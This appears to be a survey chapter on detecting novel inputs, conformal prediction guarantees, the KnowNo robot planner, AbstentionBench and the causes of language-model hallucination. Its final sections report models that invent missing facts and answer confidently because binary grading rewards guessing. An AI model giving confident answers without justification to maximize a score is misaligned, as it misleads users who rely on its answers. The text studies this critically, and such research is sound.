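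Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened a negative result. They showed that if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap but nothing else is assumed, detection is impossible even for a learner that can use any rule and decide when to stop. Every method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some such domain, where α is the share of inputs that are novel. This is 25% when half the inputs are novel. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some available rule makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri refuted this with a set of rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. A sample of familiar numbers shows only that the exception isn't in the sample.

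They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have convenient properties and are rarely the worst case. But a developer cannot use familiar examples to check the size of the gap or the smoothness of the novel density, because both depend on inputs that nobody has collected yet.

### A ceiling for detectors that use features

A network can give photographs of dogs and cats the same features, even though the photographs may never match pixel by pixel. Li, Lu and colleagues demonstrate this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test pictures correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes the two.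 The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To find out how much of this problem remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from novel pictures using a network's features. Unlike a real detector, it trains on both kinds. Its AUROC on held-out pictures estimates the best result that any detector using those features could reach. An oracle with an AUROC of 0.95 has an error of 0.05, meaning that when it compares a familiar picture with a novel one, it ranks them in the wrong order one time in twenty. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a curved boundary might separate some pictures that a flat one cannot.

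Real detectors perform well below the oracle. In four networks trained on ImageNet, much of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle came from features that were irrelevant to the novel pictures. When the researchers kept only the 32 to 256 most useful directions in feature space, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap. But the researchers needed the novel pictures to find those directions. Keeping only the 32 directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a cleaned set of new classes, made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist pictures.

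Balachandran measured a similar gap on text and documents. In one test, the novel class was posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware. A linear classifier trained on both familiar and novel posts reached an AUROC of 0.88, while detectors trained only on familiar posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Across 19 settings, classifiers trained on both familiar and novel data scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data closed the gap.

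### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on a network's outputs can't separate inputs that its features don't distinguish, and ambiguity about the label can also make a familiar input look novel. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it has several correct ImageNet labels, so a good network divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out such pictures and found that output-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, where the networks were as confident as they were about familiar pictures and every score did little better than chance.

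Across 14 networks and three novel sets, softmax confidence averaged an FPR@95 of 66.5%. The maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities also averaged more than 60%.

A test on language gave even higher acceptance rates. BART, an early language model trained on MultiNLI to classify whether one sentence follows from another, accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering collection. These results are harder to interpret because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same labels, so the model may well have classified many of them correctly.

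### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure adds what the impossibility proofs leave out, namely examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, collected a large and varied set of outliers and trained classifiers to be unsure about them. For a classifier that gives class k the probability f_k, the training loss is

L = E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x′)].

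The first term is the usual loss on a familiar input x with label y. The second is lowest when the model gives an outlier x′ the same probability for all K classes. With three classes, this second term is 1.10 for equal probabilities and 2.63 for probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

The table gives the average AUROC of softmax confidence on novel inputs from collections that the classifiers had not trained on.

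| Classifier trained on | Source of outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| 365 kinds of scene | Other ImageNet classes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Movie reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

When set to catch 95% of the novel pictures, the CIFAR-10 classifier also flagged 34.9% of familiar ones before this training and 9.5% after it. Some of the benefit carried over to inputs quite unlike the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. Variety in the outliers seems to matter. When the outliers were pictures distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected other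 novelties no better than before.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier and outliers from 597 other classes. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like those outliers. Training the classifier to give low confidence on pictures unlike those in CIFAR-10 also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in unfamiliar form, such as a cat in a blurred picture or in a photograph from another collection.

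Accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ so that it hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly trained a finished classifier on outliers for ten more rounds. Li and colleagues trained theirs with outliers from the start, for 100 rounds, with twice as many outliers as familiar pictures in each batch. The size of the loss may therefore depend on the training schedule. A developer cannot learn from either result whether the outliers resemble the novel inputs that will arrive.

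### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but they may disagree on inputs far from the data. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. Epistemic uncertainty differs from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inputs that are inherently ambiguous.

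Entropy makes the difference precise. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. An ensemble's total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(average of the predictions) = average of H(each prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The last term is the mutual information between the label Y and the choice of network Θ. It measures how much knowing which network made the prediction would reveal about the label. The next table shows the split, in bits, for two networks that tell cats from dogs.

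| Picture | Network A (cat, dog) | Network B (cat, dog) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, cat or dog | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Airplane | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike softmax confidence, epistemic uncertainty can separate the fox from the blurred picture, but it fails on the airplane because both networks make the same mistake.

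Li and colleagues argue that such agreement becomes more common as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, there would be no uncertainty about a model's parameters and so no epistemic uncertainty, but novel inputs would still exist. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks by estimating a distribution over the weights of its last layer. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened until it was close to a single ordinary network's performance.

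This experiment varied only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough data determine the weights of such a layer almost completely. Whole networks can give the same outputs on every familiar picture and still differ elsewhere, so their collapse may be less complete. The evidence is mixed. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that the epistemic uncertainty of ensembles shrinks as their networks get wider, on both novel and familiar inputs. Yet for networks trained on handwritten digits, the AUROC for detecting novel inputs rose slightly. The paper also cites work in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 became much worse at detection.

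### An extra class for everything else

Developers who have outliers can also train the classifier to recognize them as an extra class, like any other. OpenMax, by contrast, computes the probability of "unknown" without such examples. Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural fix because it gives the classifier a correct answer for novel inputs.

In one experiment, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It recognized bottles and cans as "other", since these resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This shows that the network learned what separates cups and skyscrapers from the known classes, and not a general idea of what lies outside them. Two classes are a very small sample of everything else, so the experiment is weak evidence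 of how well a broad collection would work.

### Larger models

Bigger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, including some that happen to distinguish new classes. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a detector that thresholded the maximum logit of a ResNet-18 accepted 84.6% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. With the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on images from the internet, it accepted 44.8%.

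The oracle improved slowly with model size, and its error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5% even with the largest model's features. The best of six real detectors did worse than the oracle at every size, and much of the difference again came from irrelevant features. Larger models therefore make novel classes easier to separate, but a detector still needs a way to pick out the relevant features.

Accuracy is a less reliable guide among strong models. In a set of 54 networks, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, results varied more. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so its pictures were not new to them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 models, reports that gains in accuracy from more sophisticated training do not reliably improve detection and can harm it. The pairing of model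 and detector alone explained more than 20% of the variation in results, so a detector that works well on one network may work less well on another. The close link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues found within one family of networks does not extend to every way of raising accuracy.

### Useful detectors and a different target

Later papers that address Li and colleagues' argument mostly support it. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity and found that only generative methods protected against model failure by flagging novel inputs. It also found that classifier-based detectors have complementary strengths, and recommends combining the two. Balachandran agrees about the gap between detectors and oracles, but adds that a faulty benchmark can make detectors look worse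 than they are, as with the memos.

The case for using these detectors anyway is that they catch many novel inputs. With the largest DINOv2 model, the maximum logit rejects 55% of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD while also rejecting 5% of familiar ones. For a system that would otherwise mislabel all the novel pictures, that is a large reduction in errors, provided that somebody can deal with the false alarms. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which show that no method is sure to approach the best possible rule in every domain. A detector can fall short of that rule and still be useful, as in the example with wolf-like dogs, where a detector that accepts every wolf can still reject every teacup.

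Output-based scores look better when judged by how well they catch the model's errors, the target that Guérin and colleagues prefer. A network that divides its probability among "desk", "keyboard" and "mouse" may well pick a label other than the one on record, so flagging the picture can be right even when the picture is familiar. Developers can also measure success directly, because labeled data lets them see where the model goes wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improve when the developer first removes the training examples that the model misclassifies, because otherwise the monitor learns to treat them as safe.

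New classes remain difficult with the new target. A wolf labeled "dog" is both an error and a novel input, and a monitor trained only on familiar pictures cannot tell the wolf from a wolf-like dog.

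## A promised false-alarm rate and a robot that asks for help

With only familiar examples, a developer can limit a detector's false alarms but cannot know how many novel inputs it will catch. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn any detector's score into a test with a false-alarm rate that the user picks in advance. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, uses the same calculation to decide when to ask a person for help.

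### The rank of a new score

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, divides the familiar data into two parts. In the outlier test, lower scores mean stranger inputs.

1. Train the detector on the first part.
2. Run it on the second part, the calibration set, and record the n scores.
3. Score the new input x and count the calibration scores that are as low or lower. The conformal p-value is p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
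4. Flag the input if p(x) is at or below the chosen level.

With 99 calibration scores and a level of 5%, the test flags an input when at most four calibration scores are at or below its own, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

If the new input is familiar, all 100 scores come from the same source, and the new one differs only in having come last. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has exactly a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

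This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the detector, as long as the detector was trained without the calibration data. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states the same condition. If the detector was trained on the calibration data, those inputs may look more familiar to it than new inputs of the same kind, and the test will raise too many false alarms.

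The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 99 scores per set, the false-alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About one set in forty gives a rate above 10%. Bates and colleagues therefore offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration scores, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the test flags fewer inputs, including novel ones.

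### A guarantee that random numbers can meet

If the detector ignores its input and outputs a random number, the 100 scores are still exchangeable, so the test flags 5% of familiar inputs, as promised. It also flags 5% of novel inputs, because their scores are drawn the same way, so the test meets its guarantee without distinguishing novel inputs from familiar ones.

At a 5% level, the test uses nearly the same threshold as FPR@95, so it misses a share of novel inputs about equal to the detector's FPR@95. That share is 95% for a detector that outputs random numbers, and it was 64.4% for the best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on mislabeled ImageNet pictures. Conformal calibration makes the false-alarm rate dependable but doesn't improve the detector's ranking of inputs.

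When novel inputs are rare, most alarms are false even at a 5% false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests at once, limits the share of false alarms when applied to conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged inputs are familiar.

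This guarantee makes the procedure less sensitive. Suppose 10,000 photographs arrive, ten of them novel, and α is 10%. The procedure will flag those ten and nothing else only if each has a p-value of at most 10 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0001. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 9,999. If n is exactly 9,999, each novel photograph must score below every calibration score. With a weaker detector, the procedure will often flag nothing.

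Some other standard procedures fail because all the p-values share one calibration set. Fisher's test combines many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for a large batch with three times as many inputs as calibration scores, a Fisher test set to a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They also give a correction.

### From ranks to sets of answers

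The same ranks can produce a set of plausible answers. For each of 99 labeled calibration photographs, the developer records the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, which serves as the calibration score. For a new photograph, the developer keeps every label whose probability is at least the fifth-lowest calibration score. If the new photograph is exchangeable with the calibration photographs, the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 95%.

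Suppose the fifth-lowest score is 0.20. The classifier of cats, dogs and horses then gives sets like these:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | cat |
| Blurred cat | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | cat, dog |
| Donkey | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | horse |
| House number | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.46 | cat, dog, horse |

The set for the house number is large, which a system could treat as a reason to abstain, but the donkey's set has only one member, like the tabby's. No set could contain a correct label for either novel photograph, and the 95% guarantee doesn't apply to them.

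Random scores pass this test too. If the classifier gave each label an unrelated random number, each label would stay in the set with 95% probability. The sets would include the true label as often as promised and contain 2.85 of the three labels on average.

Coverage, the share of sets that contain the truth, is also only an average over familiar inputs. If nine in ten photographs are easy and their sets always contain the true label, coverage on the remaining tenth can be as low as 50% while the average stays at 95%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method predicting a number can guarantee the same coverage at every input, for every distribution, only if its intervals have infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously.

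### A robot that asks when two plans remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used prediction sets to decide when a robot should consult a person. In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, handles the instruction in four steps.

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible actions, labeled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
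2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo records the probability of each letter. Probabilities of whole sentences would be a worse score, because they depend heavily on the sentence's length.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. The threshold comes from 400 calibration scenarios in which a person has marked the right option.
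4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot meets next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Whole tasks can still be exchangeable, so Ren and colleagues treat each task as one data point and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step.

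The researchers tested two physical robots, one sorting toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences and one working in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total probability passes a cut-off. They had tuned the cut-off in simulation so that both methods planned equally well.

| Task | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
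|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets, and asking for help made a large difference. But the robot asked for help in two thirds of the kitchen trials and nearly all the sorting trials. It also completed less than the targeted 85% of kitchen tasks, because the guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out whatever it plans.

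The tests used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, so the rates of asking are weak evidence of how often a planner built on a current model would ask for help. A planning-only test with GPT-3.5 illustrates the effect of a poor score. GPT-3.5 favored options D and E regardless of their content. With it, KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

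The proof also assumes that the person always answers correctly, so the plan can be wrong only when the right option is missing from the set. If several wrong options remain, the person sees the problem and stops the robot, but if only one remains, the robot acts on it without asking. This error is an unknown unknown, and the guarantee permits such errors in up to 15% of kitchen tasks.

Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenarios from the same distribution, so the experiments contained no unanticipated kinds of task. Option E lets the model reject its own proposals, but only if the model assigns that option enough probability. The language model also depends on the text description. If the vision system labeled the metal bowl as plastic, the description would give no sign that the plan was unsafe, and the robot might put metal in the microwave.

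### Weighting the calibration data

An outlier test is meant to detect departures from exchangeability, although harmless changes can also trigger it. Prediction sets lose their guarantee under such departures. Researchers have proposed several ways to recover part of that guarantee, each of which requires information about the change.

Tibshirani and colleagues consider covariate shift, where some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. They weight each calibration score by the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how many times more common an input like x is in use than in the calibration data. The weight's share of the total is

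w(Xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input and the sum runs over the calibration inputs. A weighted count then replaces the ordinary one.

They tried this on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, aiming for 90% coverage and averaging the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the true values when there was no shift. Coverage fell to 82.2% when the researchers resampled the test data to favor certain conditions, and weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%.

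A developer rarely knows the true ratios but can estimate them from a large set of unlabeled inputs collected in use. For example, the developer can train a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of having been collected in use, the estimated ratio is proportional to p̂/(1 − p̂). On the airfoil data, estimated ratios gave 91.0% coverage.

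The method can correct for a season with more dogs and fewer cats, but not for a new kind of animal, such as a donkey. The theory requires that every input seen in use could also have occurred in calibration. A donkey could not have, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. If the developer knew that ratio, the formula would correctly return a prediction set containing every possible answer. With 99 calibration inputs of weight 1 and a 95% target, it does this for any new input with a weight above 5.2, because that input takes more than 5% of the total weight. But a developer who knew the ratio would already know that the input was novel.

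*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same weighting for label shift, where the classes change in frequency but each class keeps its usual appearance. An unanticipated class never appears in the calibration data, so the correction is again unavailable.

### Adjusting after each mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to know the shift by learning from errors as they occur. Their method makes a series of predictions and changes the error level after each one:

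αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used for prediction t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Over T predictions, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ), however the data change. At these settings the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

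Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of volatility for twelve stocks. Its coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows for all twelve. For comparison, they selected four of the stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them, with coverage far from 90%. One was Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, whose volatility the fixed method failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 American election, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped at each change of time zone, while the adaptive method's did not.

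The adaptive method needs the true answer after every prediction. Forecasts of stock prices and vote counts can be checked this way, but a photo classifier in use may never receive the correct label for a donkey it mislabeled. Even with feedback, the correction comes after the first error. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. If every tenth photograph is novel, a system can miss all the novel ones, cover all the others, and still reach its 90% coverage target.

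### Bounding the loss of coverage

A developer can also leave the method as it is and ask how much coverage a shift could cost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that

coverage loss ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Z is the sequence of calibration points and the test point, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the test point and the i-th calibration point swapped. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The developer fixes the weights wᵢ in advance and might, for example, give recent data more weight.

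For independent data, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped points. If 3% of inputs in use are novel and the rest are unchanged, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.03. Coverage then falls by at most about 6 percentage points, from a promised 95% to at least 89%. The actual figure would be about 92% if the sets never contained the correct answer for novel inputs and kept their 95% coverage on the rest. For an input from a distribution that does not overlap with that of the calibration data, the distance is 1, and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero.

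Barber and colleagues illustrate the weights with data on electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of intervals weighted toward recent data stayed close to it. This weighting works if the present resembles the recent past, but an unanticipated event may not resemble it.

To use the bound, the developer needs to know how much the distribution will change, but not what will change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the densities of both distributions, and that no general guarantee is possible for arbitrary test data. The distance can also overstate the problem because it counts changes that don't affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces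 it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The developer still has to know this distance. In one of the paper's examples, the older bound cannot certify 90% coverage at any setting, while the new bound gives an interval whose coverage reaches 90% in the limit of large samples.

### An error limit for language-model answers

A prediction set is of little use to someone who wants one answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) therefore limits the error rate among the answers a system gives, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers. Its method, CIC, works with any measure of uncertainty, such as how much several sampled answers disagree.

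The developer marks the model's answers to a set of calibration questions as right or wrong, and fixes a list of K uncertainty thresholds in advance. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, CIC computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the K bounds. It then picks the threshold that lets through the most answers, among those whose bound is no higher than the target error rate. If no threshold qualifies, CIC reports that the target is unattainable.

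The choice of bound affects how often the system answers. Suppose a threshold lets through 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, with K at 20 and δ at 5%. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(K/δ)/2n) to the observed 5% error rate and gives 10.5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives about 7%. If the target is 8%, the system can use this threshold only with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

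Dong and Shinnou report that CIC kept errors within the target across seven language models and several measures of uncertainty. But their printed algorithm doesn't quite match the theorem. It takes its thresholds from the calibration data and uses δ for each one, while the proof requires thresholds fixed in advance and δ/K for each. A developer who copied the algorithm would lose the stated guarantee. The proof also assumes that the questions are independent draws, which is stronger than the exchangeability stated in the paper.

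CIC limits how many confident errors get through but does not identify them, so a false answer with a low uncertainty score still passes the threshold. Like the bound for image classifiers, the limit no longer holds when users start asking about an unfamiliar subject. It also fails to hold after an update to the language model, because the proof assumes that the model and how it samples answers stay fixed. After either change, the developer needs newly marked answers before relying on the old target again.

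## Language models that answer when they should decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of whether language models decline to answer when they should. It evaluated 20 models on 20 collections of questions and found that even the best models often gave a definite answer where none was justified. In its introductory example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight before giving a dose. In this test the model itself has to decline, whereas conformal methods such as CIC withhold answers after the model has written them.

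### Six kinds of question

Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 collections from a shortlist of 82 and made three more by taking problems from standard mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. A problem about shopping, for example, might lose its prices and keep only "How much did she pay?". The table lists the six situations the benchmark covers, with invented examples.

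| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Will people ever meet another civilization? |
| False premise | In what year did Einstein land on the Moon? |
| Answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Answer depends on personal views | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
| Missing facts | A patient has a cough. Which drug does she need? |
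| Unclear intention | What is the capital of Georgia? |

A response counts as an abstention if it doesn't answer the question directly, whether it says "I don't know", points out a false premise, or answers only part of the question. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and response and labels whether the response is an abstention. Its labels agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between the tested models may come from labeling errors.

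Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. A model that always abstained would have a recall of 100%, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models' main fault was answering too often.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one collection of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a collection of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Among the Llama 3.1 models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to average recall. Greater accuracy didn't reliably improve recall either. More accurate models declined more often on mathematics problems with missing facts, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

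Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before their final answer. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, which this training targets, although they got more of the answerable questions right. When a question left out necessary facts, they often made them up and solved the resulting problem. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

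Raising the reasoning limit of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) improved its accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on one collection and fell on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Comparing the Tülu 3 models, which were released at successive stages of training, helps identify the cause. Training on example responses, and then on people's preferences between responses, raised recall in most situations, though not when facts were missing. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness trains models to give definite answers even when they shouldn't.

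The reasoning often contained doubts that didn't appear in the final answer. When the judging model also read the reasoning, precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose developers had optimized it to write "Wait" and criticize its own steps. Some of the doubt is therefore a stylistic habit that also appears on answerable questions, rather than evidence that the model recognized a flawed question and answered it anyway.

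A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, helped both ordinary and reasoning models. It described situations in which to abstain and raised recall without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves models' ability to reason about uncertainty. The prompt also describes the kinds of situation in the test, so its success is weak evidence that it would help with flawed questions of kinds its author didn't anticipate.

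### What counts as novel

Like the vision-language models that Lin and colleagues tested, a language model that trained on much of the web and answers in free text has no clear boundary between familiar and novel inputs. Novelty is also a poor guide to whether the model should answer. The dog owner's question is ordinary but has no answer as it stands, while a question about a newly written poem may be new to the model but easy to answer from the poem.

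Invented names are sure to be new to a model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 language models on 200 made-up names of microbe species. The prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species, but the models classified the nonexistent species in about a third of responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" 97.5% of the time. A model that answered "NA" to every name would get a perfect score, so the best results don't show that a model can tell an invented species from a rare real one.

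*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has had no chance to learn. If 20 of the first 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the notebook. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will belong to people whose birthday the model has never seen.

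They prove that a calibrated model will get at least roughly that share of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In most text that mentions a birthday, the author knows the date and states it. A model that imitates such text also outputs a date, even when the right one can't be determined from its training data. The proof applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, and allows for small errors that shrink as the data grow.

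Later training can still teach the model to decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research, says that hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) are therefore not inevitable.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns zero. A model tuned to maximize its score should therefore never decline. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for declining, but may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

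Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while declining still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, which is Chow's rule on a different scale. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

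The table shows how this affects two hypothetical models on 100 questions. The cautious model gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines 40. The bold model gets 54 right and 46 wrong.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | −84 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −40 | −360 |

The bold model scores higher only when errors have no penalty. At a target of 0.9, declining every question would score higher than either model, so even the cautious one needs to decline more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it adjusts how often it declines to suit whatever target it is given. They want these targets in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the others still reward guessing.

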